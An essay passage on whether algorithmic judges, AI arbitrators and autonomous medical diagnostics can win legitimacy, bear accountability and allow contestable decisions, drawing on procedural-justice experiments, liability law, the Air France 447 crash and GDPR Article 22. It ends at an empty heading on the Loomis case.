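Psychologists have studied perceived legitimacy mainly through *procedural justice*, meaning people's sense that a decision-maker treated them fairly, whatever the result. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker showed in the 1970s that people in a dispute care about controlling how their side is presented, as well as about winning. Tom Tyler found that people who think a procedure was fair are more willing to accept the decision and obey the law. People value having a say even when it has little effect on the outcome, provided they feel that someone listened. They also value being given reasons, especially when they lose.

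If people see machine judges as unfair, then, a court that adopted them might get better decisions and less obedience.

### The robot court experiments

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether Americans see machine judges that way. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people, sampled to match the national population, a short story about a 25-year-old called John Smith. Each person read one of three versions, and John lost in all of them. He failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, was denied bail on a marijuana charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery.

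The researchers varied three other things at random. The decider was either a human or an algorithm, and participants received the same assurance that it was highly accurate. John either had a hearing or did not. When the algorithm decided, a hearing meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision followed either a flowchart that anyone could retrace or reasoning too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

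| Average change in fairness rating | 2020, three stories | 2021, bail only |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable reasoning instead of opaque | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The fairness gap is therefore about half a point. Chen and colleagues thought it might be wider for sentencing, which involves moral judgment and years in prison, than for a dispute over a smudged lens, but they found no clear difference. The type of case mattered more than the type of decider. An algorithm that sentenced John to prison scored about 4.4, while a human arbitrator who refused his refund scored about 3.6.

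A hearing raised the algorithm's score about as much as the human's, and so did understandable reasoning. In the larger experiment, the two together added 0.58 points, the same as the gap between the human and the algorithm. An algorithm that heard John and reasoned in a way he could follow therefore scored about as well as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting," but a human who did both would still have scored higher. An agency whose officials decide on paper and explain little could perhaps close the gap this way, but a court that already gives hearings and clear reasons couldn't.

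Critics doubt that a hearing before a machine means anything. An article in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges only compute, so they can't make people feel that someone has listened to their argument. The experiments only partly contradict this, because the participants imagined John's hearing, and a person who has really lost his liberty after talking to a computer might feel differently.

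Chen and colleagues asked what people believed about each decider and estimated how much of the gap each belief explained. Lower perceived accuracy accounted for 29% of it, and lower perceived thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the decider understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the belief that John felt able to voice his arguments for 2%. They infer that the gap could shrink or reverse once people learn that machines are more accurate.

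That inference is shaky because it relies on a strong statistical assumption that, as they acknowledge, nobody can check with these data. Someone who simply dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it lower on every question, including the one about accuracy, even though each participant had just read that the decider in the story was highly accurate.

### Telling people how well each decider performs

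A better test is to give people performance figures. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between pairs of deciders for pretrial release and for bank loans. Each decider was labeled human or algorithm, and respondents saw the rate of crime or default among the people it approved and how often it wrongly turned down white and minority defendants or applicants. An algorithm could therefore have a visibly better record than the human it was paired with.

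Performance strongly influenced people's choices, and they held humans and algorithms to much the same standards. When performance was equal, they preferred the human on average, because a sizable group believed that humans do better in the real world. A group of roughly the same size believed the opposite and tended to prefer the algorithm, but slightly less strongly. So a good record wins acceptance for a machine, but people's earlier beliefs still affect their choices when they can see the figures.

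People may also choose an algorithm to decide but view a human's decisions more favorably. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, over 60% of participants chose to have an algorithm decide, but they rated the decisions more favorably when a human made them. A court that asked people in advance whether they would accept a machine might therefore overestimate how favorably they would view the machine's decisions.

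Explaining the reasons for a person's own case can greatly narrow the gap between how people rate automated and human decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans official letters that refused a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university place. When the letters gave no reasons, people rated the automated decisions almost 0.6 points lower than the human ones on a seven-point scale. The difference fell to about 0.2 when the letter explained the particular refusal, for instance that the daycare centers the mother had chosen were full. But ratings also rose when the letter gave only the uninformative reason that the decision followed the "applicable regulations."

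In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 observations in total. They added a hybrid in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final say. The most troubling result is that this eliminated the fairness gap between human and AI judges even when the human barely looked at the case. They warn of "human-washing," in which a nominal human makes a bad algorithmic process look legitimate. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a much smaller experiment with 264 people, participants also rated hybrid decisions much like human ones.

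The evidence is mixed. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* found that people rated judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI. Black participants in that study gave higher legitimacy ratings than white and Hispanic participants, whereas in the hybrid experiments human review closed the gap completely for white participants but only partly for Black liberals. These differences make it hard to predict how any particular group will react.

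Still, if a token reviewer satisfies most people, surveys justify little more than having a human sign the machine's decisions. Anyone who thinks courts need humans to make the decisions has to argue from the right to decide, or from one of the other objections.

### The umpire's call

In sport, an official's authority is sometimes part of what makes the result correct. In *Bad Call* (2016), a book about technology and refereeing, Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Christopher Higgins argue that umpires traditionally had a better view than the crowd and more skill at judging what they saw. Umpires also had what the book calls "ontological authority," the power to make something so by declaring it. When an umpire gives a batter out, the batter is out, even if everyone later agrees that the umpire was wrong.

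Television took away much of the official's advantage in seeing what happened. Collins and his coauthors therefore think technology should correct only the errors that viewers can plainly see on a replay, and leave the other decisions to the official. They object to computer graphics that show an estimated path of the ball as if it were an exact record.

Cricket has built a version of this into its rules. A batter is out *leg before wicket* if the ball hits his body, usually his leg, when it would otherwise have hit the wicket, the three upright stumps behind him. Other conditions cover where the ball bounced and where it struck him. Nobody can observe whether the ball would have hit the wicket, just as a court cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In a review, a tracking system projects the ball's path. If at least half of the ball would have hit the wicket,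 the batter is out. If the ball would have missed completely, he is not out. If less than half would have hit, the umpire's original decision stands, a result known as "umpire's call."

Take a ball about 7.2 centimeters wide that meets all the other conditions. The tracking system projects that 2 centimeters of its width would have clipped the outside stump:

2 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 28%, which is less than half.

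The batter stays if the umpire said "not out" and the fielding side asked for the review, but he is out on the same projection if the umpire said "out" and he asked for the review himself. If the overlap had been 5 centimeters, or 69%, he would be out whatever the umpire had said.

Measurement error only partly justifies the rule. A projection that shows the ball barely touching could be wrong, but if the best estimate is that the ball would have hit, giving the batter out would usually be the most accurate decision, unless the umpire noticed something the cameras missed. The Indian captain Virat Kohli made roughly this complaint in 2021. Cricket's governing body kept the rule that year. Anil Kumble, who chaired its cricket committee, said the review system was meant to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role as the decision-maker.

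Within that narrow band, cricket is close to Rawls's pure procedural justice, because its rules make the right result depend on what the umpire decided. The umpire has this power because the sport's authorities chose to grant it, and they could have given it to the tracking system instead, as tennis has at many tournaments. A court can't use the same rule for questions of fact, because a verdict changes a defendant's legal position but not whether he committed the burglary.

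### What consent can authorize

Authority to decide can also come from consent. In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to let a private person settle it, and courts will generally enforce the result. The arbitrator's authority doesn't come from voters, so the argument about elected and appointed officials doesn't apply. If consent is enough, two companies should be able to choose a machine to settle their dispute.

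In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, opened an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes with two parties and no live testimony (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both sides must opt in, and if either refuses, they get an ordinary arbitration.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their claims and evidence, then confirm that the AI has summarized them accurately. The AI analyzes the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final award. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* quotes an association official as saying that the human "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award."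 It also reports that the association projects a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75.

The parties are therefore agreeing that a machine will write the draft and a person will decide. Consent alone doesn't explain why a person decides, since two companies could agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin. The reason may be partly legal, since some countries, including France, require arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons. The association may also want to reassure customers, and the hybrid experiments suggest that a person's signature would.

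This consent is unusually good because both sides choose the AI for a particular type of dispute, can check its summary of their case, and lose only time and money by refusing. John Smith's camera dispute went to arbitration because the retailer's purchase terms required it, which is consent only in a weak sense. A defendant at a bail hearing doesn't consent at all, so the machine's authority over him would have to come from the legislature.

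Even in a construction dispute, the parties consent to a process in which a human really reviews the draft. Before opting in, a careful company would want to know how long arbitrators spend on each draft and how often they change the result.

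## Accountability: who answers for a wrong decision

The American Arbitration Association says that a human arbitrator remains responsible for an award that AI drafted. This could mean that the arbitrator has to explain the award, has to pay if it wrongly costs someone money, or deserves blame if he was careless. "Accountability" covers all three, and they often fall on different people.

Suppose a hospital radiologist reads chest X-rays with an AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool marks nothing on one man's X-ray, the radiologist clears him, and a year later he learns that he already had a small tumor when the X-ray was taken.

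- *Explaining.* The radiologist can tell him what she saw and why it didn't worry her, but not why the tool missed the tumor. Only the maker's engineers could find that out, perhaps by discovering that few of the X-rays they trained it on showed tumors behind the collarbone.
- *Paying.* The money comes from the hospital's insurer, because a hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees.
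- *Deserving blame.* If the hospital's managers allowed her 30 seconds for each X-ray to save money, most of the blame is probably theirs. If she had plenty of time and hardly looked, it is hers.

If she looked carefully, and most good radiologists would have missed the tumor too, nobody may deserve blame.

### From "someone must answer" to "a human must decide"

Many people who accept that a machine diagnoses more accurately still want a doctor in charge, so that someone answers for the mistakes. Their argument is:

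1. Someone must answer for every serious decision.
2. A machine can't answer for a decision.
3. So a human must make every serious decision.

Wanting someone to answer for a wrong decision is reasonable. An injured patient may need money and is owed an explanation, and people tend to take more care when they will face consequences for a mistake.

Whether a machine can answer for a wrong decision depends on whether that means explaining it, compensating the victim or being punished. A language model can write an explanation, though perhaps not a true one, but it can't pay. Some lawyers have proposed making AI systems legal persons, as companies are, but *Towards Protecting the Injured Party from Errors and Hallucinations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that they would have no assets to compensate a victim with. A legislature could make owners set money aside for each system, but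 then the owners would be paying. Nobody knows how to punish a diagnostic tool in a way that would matter to it.

People and institutions can answer for decisions they didn't make, so a machine's inability to answer for its own mistakes doesn't by itself justify keeping a human judge. A hospital pays when a nurse gives the wrong dose, even though its directors never met the patient. If a machine gives the wrong diagnosis, the company that made it, the hospital that bought it or the official who approved it could answer for the mistake.

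### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the best reason to doubt that any of them could. He thinks it is just to hold people responsible only for what they could control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this rule well. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect that.

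Matthias argues that machines that learn don't fit the rule, because their makers gradually lose control of them. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. What a neural network has learned is spread across a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its maker can only test it and watch what it does. If it keeps learning after it is sold, the tests go out of date, and some mistakes are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error. For example, an office elevator that adapts to traffic might strand an executive for half an hour and make him miss a meeting. Its maker couldn't have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to be responsible.

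Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks that when it misdiagnoses a healthy person with cancer, the programmer did the best he could and can't justly be held responsible.

In a footnote, Matthias considers having a doctor verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, which would keep a human judge. He calls this the "trivial solution." It fails because the program is meant for places where no such doctor is available, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. He doesn't expect people to give up learning machines either, and wants morality and law to find another way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

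The responsibility gap is smaller if we separate paying for an error from deserving blame for it, a distinction Matthias mostly doesn't make. A company can pay for an error it couldn't have predicted. If one patient in 1,000 suffers an error that costs $20,000 to put right, the maker can add $20 to the price of each test and compensate every patient affected. Matthias says that statistics don't settle responsibility, since knowing that 97% of elevators run almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. He is right that statistics don't show who deserves blame for a particular error, but a hospital that knows a tool's error rate can explain why it accepted that rate, and it can deserve blame if the rate was too high.

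People also make errors for which nobody deserves blame, so keeping a human judge doesn't ensure that someone is to blame for every error. Matthias describes a technician remotely steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss. A careful doctor who misses a very rare disease is in much the same position.

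A more practical danger is that several parties could answer for a wrong decision and each blames another. The maker says the hospital used the tool on the wrong patients, the hospital says the doctor should have noticed the error, and the doctor says the tool was defective. A patient who has to sue all three may give up. The remedy is to decide, before anyone uses the machine, who will answer for its mistakes. The same applies to AI agents that act without a person approving each step.

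### Who is liable when a doctor uses AI

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor departed from accepted practice, or acted unreasonably given the medical knowledge of the time, and that this caused harm. In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen considered how this applies to a doctor advised by an AI in eight situations. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* that the doctor might be liable in only two of them. "Standard care" in the table means what doctors normally do for such a patient.

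| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for this patient | No harm | Harm, possible liability |
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Harm, probably no liability | No harm |
| Unusual care, right for this patient | No harm | Harm, probably no liability |
| Unusual care, wrong for this patient | Harm, possible liability | No harm |

A doctor who gives standard care is fairly safe from liability, whatever an AI advises. Even if she rejects unusual advice that would have saved her patient, she probably owes no damages. The law therefore gives her a reason to follow an AI only when it recommends standard care, so patients lose the benefit of its advice when that advice is better.

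Saenz and colleagues note that mock jurors often excused a doctor who had followed bad advice to give unusual care. Other research, described in the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), found that jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable if the radiologist had disagreed with the AI about signs of a brain bleed or cancer. If real juries behave like this, doctors are legally safest when they agree with the machine. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) warns of the same pressure. Most legal experts think that a doctor remains responsible when AI only assists her, but as AI becomes part of standard care, she may also be liable for ignoring it. A hospital that keeps her as a check on the machine would then be relying on someone who takes a legal risk whenever she overrules it.

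Saenz and colleagues are less worried about this. They expect courts to favor doctors who follow a thoroughly tested autonomous system, though one of the coauthors, Michael Abràmoff, founded a company that makes such a system. They concede that the law will become clear only when courts have decided real cases.

Medical organizations disagree about who should be liable when these tools cause harm. Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA), quoted in Law360, said the Federation of State Medical Boards had issued principles that would make the doctor solely liable. The AMA wants liability to be shared, and Ehrenfeld suggested that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. That rule is sensible, and it would often make someone other than the doctor responsible. A radiologist can look twice at an X-ray, but only the maker can retrain the tool, and only the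 hospital can give her more time.

Makers have some ability to avoid paying damages. Patients can sue them for careless design or testing, but Saenz and colleagues note that makers' contracts with hospitals may cap what the makers owe. Brian Sheppard, a law professor, told AJMC that he suspects software companies will be in a better position to "immunize themselves from liability."

Liability affects what hospitals buy. When a doctor signs the diagnosis, familiar malpractice rules and insurance apply, and the hospital knows roughly what it is risking. When no doctor reviews the machine's diagnosis, the hospital has to find out who will pay for a mistake, and the answer may depend on a contract that no court has tested. A cautious hospital will probably prefer to have a doctor sign, even if her review adds little accuracy.

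### Screening eyes without a doctor

In one area of medicine, the maker of a diagnostic AI has accepted liability for its errors. The system, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it for adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with retinopathy. It is autonomous, meaning that no clinician has to interpret the images or the result, and it was the first such diagnostic AI that the FDA authorized in any field of medicine.

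Clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough, and another looks for small hemorrhages and other signs of damage, then combines them into a single result. Patients with more than mild disease go to an eye specialist.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial behind the FDA's decision. It enrolled 900 people at 10 primary-care sites. For the ground truth, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist center in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers could fully compare the two results for 819 people:

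| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| System detected it | 173 | 65 |
| System didn't detect it | 25 | 556 |

The system found about 87% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. It beat the targets the researchers had set in advance, and it caught all 16 people with the most advanced form. The comparison leaves out 40 people for whom the Wisconsin center had no complete grading. If the system had been wrong about all of them, it would have found only about 81% of those with the disease. Abràmoff's own company makes the system, but he and his colleagues froze the software before the trial and used an outside center to check it. Freezing it also removes one of Matthias's worries, since the tested system didn't keep changing.

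Someone still has to answer for patients like the 25 the system missed. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the maker assumes this liability by contract, and calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional. It may be feasible here because the task is narrow and the maker can estimate how many errors it will have to pay for. Most false alarms also do limited damage, because an eye specialist examines the patient next. A maker would find it much harder to estimate the cost of errors by a system that gave general medical advice.

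The contract may not cover everything a doctor would have answered for. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system sent only five of them to a specialist. Its task was to find diabetic retinopathy, so this wasn't a malfunction, but an eye doctor examining the same retinas might have noticed the enlarged cups. If one of the other six later lost their sight to glaucoma, the maker could say its product had worked as promised, and the clinic could say it had never offered a full eye examination.

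Obstacles other than liability evidently also limit the use of such systems. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that only 0.09% of nearly five million patients with diabetes, whose records came from 62 American healthcare organizations, had received an AI eye exam. The rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while the use of older forms of remote eye imaging nearly tripled. The researchers blamed cost, lack of awareness and the difficulty of fitting the exams into a clinic's routine. Medicare's national payment for the exam was $45.75 in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*.

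Use has probably grown since then. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* (2026) says a competitor, Aeye Health, has announced a wider rollout through the medical-records system Epic. Both reports come from the companies, and neither includes a patient count.

For many patients, the alternative to the machine is no exam at all, as Matthias assumed for his biopsy program. About 40 million Americans with diabetes need a yearly eye exam, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) cites studies in which more than half of patients miss it. Usually nobody answers for a disease that goes undetected because the patient never saw a doctor.

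### Laws that reserve decisions for clinicians

Some American states require a human to make certain decisions even when a machine's maker or an insurer can be held responsible. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to process requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. A machine can still approve a request, which makes sense because an insurer saves money by refusing care and the patient bears the harm if the refusal is wrong.

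Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork and some other support. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

Utah, by contrast, began a trial in January 2026 in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the system renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The company took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI. As with the eye exam, the task is narrow, because a clinician has already prescribed the drug once and the trial excludes riskier drugs such as opioids.

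California's law ensures that a professional who could lose their license makes each refusal, but not that they give it much thought. In 2023 ProPublica reported that in two months doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

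### Judges who answer for little

The argument from accountability also depends on human judges answering for their decisions, and some hardly do. In 1971 Harold Stump, a judge in Indiana, approved a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilized. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl, who went to the hospital believing surgeons would remove her appendix. She learned the truth after she married and failed to become pregnant, and she sued. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune from her claim for damages, because approving the petition was a judicial act within his court's broad powers.

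This immunity is defensible, because almost every case has a loser, and judges who feared a lawsuit from each of them might decide timidly. But it means that courts already accept serious decisions from people who will never have to pay damages for their mistakes. If a state replaced a bail judge with an algorithm and compensated people who were wrongly jailed, they would get more, in this one respect, than many do now.

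Defenders of human judges can reply that people still blamed Stump, and rightly, because he knew what the petition asked for and could have refused it. Blaming him has some value even without damages, since it lets people acknowledge that someone wronged the victim, and other judges may remember it. This is probably the strongest part of the case for a human decider, but it holds only if the human knew enough and had enough control to deserve the blame.

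### The moral crumple zone

An institution can also keep a human in place who has little control over the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they could barely control, protecting the reputation of the technology and its designers.

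One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot shut off, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots pulled back on his stick and raised the nose, although a pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall.

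The design of the aircraft made the mistake harder to notice. The two pilots' sticks weren't linked, so when one pushed forward and the other pulled back, neither could feel what the other was doing. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

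The official investigation found several causes, including the crew's training and the way the system presented information. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only late in its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish thinks the rules encouraged this focus on the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover after that counts as the pilot's failure. Yet hours of watching a machine fly leave pilots less alert and less practiced, and they take over only when something has already gone wrong.

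In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of involuntary manslaughter and held them, not the pilots, solely responsible for the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023 because it found some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash. Legal blame can therefore shift away from the operator, and Elish, who was writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability, did not claim otherwise. But the ruling came 17 years after the crash, and each company was fined only €225,000, the maximum allowed. Both companies have denied the charges, and the legal fight is expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

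Elish doesn't oppose automation, which she notes has made flying much safer overall. She also doesn't think every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Its operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software, and newspapers blamed the computer.

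### What the human must be able to know and do

Matthias's two conditions, knowledge and control, are a good test of whether a reviewer can answer for a decision. To meet the knowledge condition, the radiologist at the start should see the X-ray herself, not just the tool's output, and should know how often the tool is wrong and which tumors it tends to miss. If the tool's maker keeps that information secret, the maker should answer for the errors it would have helped her catch.

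Control means she can act on what she sees. She needs enough time to look, enough practice at reading X-rays unaided, and the power to overrule the tool or order another scan. Overruling it also has to be a real option. If her manager questions every disagreement with the tool but never an agreement, or if juries punish only doctors who depart from it, she has a strong reason not to overrule it even when she is allowed to.

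Even under good conditions, a doctor may not catch an AI's mistakes, since experiments have found that doctors sometimes accept its wrong advice. But good conditions make it fair to ask her for an explanation, and to blame her if she was careless. The hospital should answer for the pace of work it sets, and the maker for the faults of its tool. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim can't know enough about the patient to answer for refusing it, so the insurer that designed the job should.

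## Contestability: the chance to challenge a decision

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation wants someone to review the refusal and change it. She may not care much who is accountable for it. People who defend human judges on grounds of contestability fear that she loses the chance of a review when a machine decides.

Suppose an insurer's software refuses a patient a knee operation because the insurer's records show no physiotherapy in the past six months. She has just finished a course, but the clinic never sent in its records. Publishing the rule about physiotherapy makes the insurer's system transparent, and a letter telling her that the missing physiotherapy was the reason gives her an explanation. But she can contest the refusal only if she can send the clinic's records to someone who will consider them and has the power to approve the operation.

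Contestability is also different from accuracy. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate canceled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated grades for 175,000 students, partly from their schools' past results. Students had no way to appeal the predicted part of the grade, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Many of the predictions were presumably right, but students couldn't contest those either. By contrast, when a traffic camera misreads a license plate, the driver can usually get the fine canceled by sending a photograph of her car.

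Explaining a legal decision does more than help people appeal it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that lawmakers require reasons largely to restrain human decision-makers, who want their colleagues' approval and don't want a higher court to overturn their decisions. A machine has no reputation to protect, so its explanations are useful mainly if somebody can act on them.

### What a working challenge needs

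A challenge can fail at four points:

- *Notice.* The person has to find out about the decision in time to respond. In 2013 Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and it could find fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. By 2015 it had flagged 40,195 claims on its own, and about 85% of those findings were false. The agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million.
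- *Grounds.* She has to know enough to point to a mistake. Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, describes two refugees in Canada who lost their status after officials matched their photographs with those of Kenyan students. They objected that the match had probably come from facial recognition, which is unreliable for Black women. A court overturned the decision in 2022, mainly because the tribunal had given inadequate reasons for not looking into this. Daly adds that courts usually see only the material that was before the decision-maker, which may not show how software influenced the result.
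- *A reviewer who can change the result.* The reviewer must be able to consider new facts and replace the decision. A call center that can only read the refusal aloud doesn't count.
- *Time.* The change has to come while it can still help. When Britain used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades in 2020, a student who sued could at best have won a declaration that her grade was unlawful, in Daly's view, and no court was likely to order a university to admit her. The government dropped the algorithm after public protests.

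None of these strictly requires a human, so anyone who wants a person to hear the appeal needs a further argument. Cary Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers with a fully automated tool, and that customers who have used it are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute.

### Three forms of a right to a human decision

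Many governments already endorse a "right to human decision," including those of Canada, China, the United States and Uruguay, as well as the European Union and the African Union. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, separates three versions of it:

- *Appeal.* The machine decides, and the person can take the decision to a human reviewer.
- *Opt-out.* The person can ask for a human instead of the machine. The White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" proposed this, though only "where appropriate."
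- *Bar.* Machines may not make certain kinds of decisions at all.

An appeal helps only people who complain. An opt-out may require people to choose before they know what the machine would have decided, so they have to guess whether a human would treat them better. A ban on machine decisions protects people who would never complain, but it also applies to people who would have preferred a machine.

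Canada has a mild bar on fully automated decisions. A directive requires federal institutions to rate each automated system on a four-level scale of impact, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision, though a machine may advise (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Daly points out that the directive sets no penalty for breaking this rule, and that the rating depends partly on whether a decision is reversible. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to demand money from people on welfare, might therefore have escaped Canada's requirement, because the state could always cancel a debt.

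Under some rules, the only decision a machine can't make on its own is a refusal. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system queue cases for review but not reject anyone on its own. California's law on insurance refusals works much the same way.

All three versions assume that people can tell a human decision from a machine's. This is increasingly difficult when the human sees a machine's score before deciding, and European law has had to deal with the problem.

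### Article 22 and the credit score

In 1978, France barred its courts from judging human behavior by automated processing alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, extends a broader version of that rule to companies and most public bodies. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must rest "solely" on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect or a similarly significant one, such as the refusal of an online loan.

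European regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, but it has exceptions. An organization may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or on consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

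A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve every result. Under the regulators' guidelines, though, human involvement must be meaningful and not "a token review." The case is harder when one company produces a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but it kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. If the lender had then said that its own staff decided, although they couldn't explain the score, nobody would have had to answer her challenge.

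In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025 the same court strengthened people's grounds for a challenge, in the case of an Austrian who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must put the claim to a regulator or court. People can also ask a company what data it holds on them and how it used the data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work.

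In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening several parts of the GDPR. One change, to Article 22, would make clear that a company relying on an exception may use a machine even where a human could have decided. A draft from the EU's member states dropped this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but final talks can't start until the European Parliament has agreed on its own, White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until the talks produce a new law, Article 22 applies as written.

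Britain has already relaxed its version of the bar on automated decisions. Since February 5, 2026, organizations there may let machines make most significant decisions by default, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. In return, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), they must give the person information about the decision and a chance to respond, get human intervention and contest the result.

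Recital 61 of the EU's 2024 AI Act allows AI to support judges but not replace them, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but aren't binding by themselves. The Act's binding provisions classify AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, and Article 14 requires human oversight of such systems.

### The Loomis case

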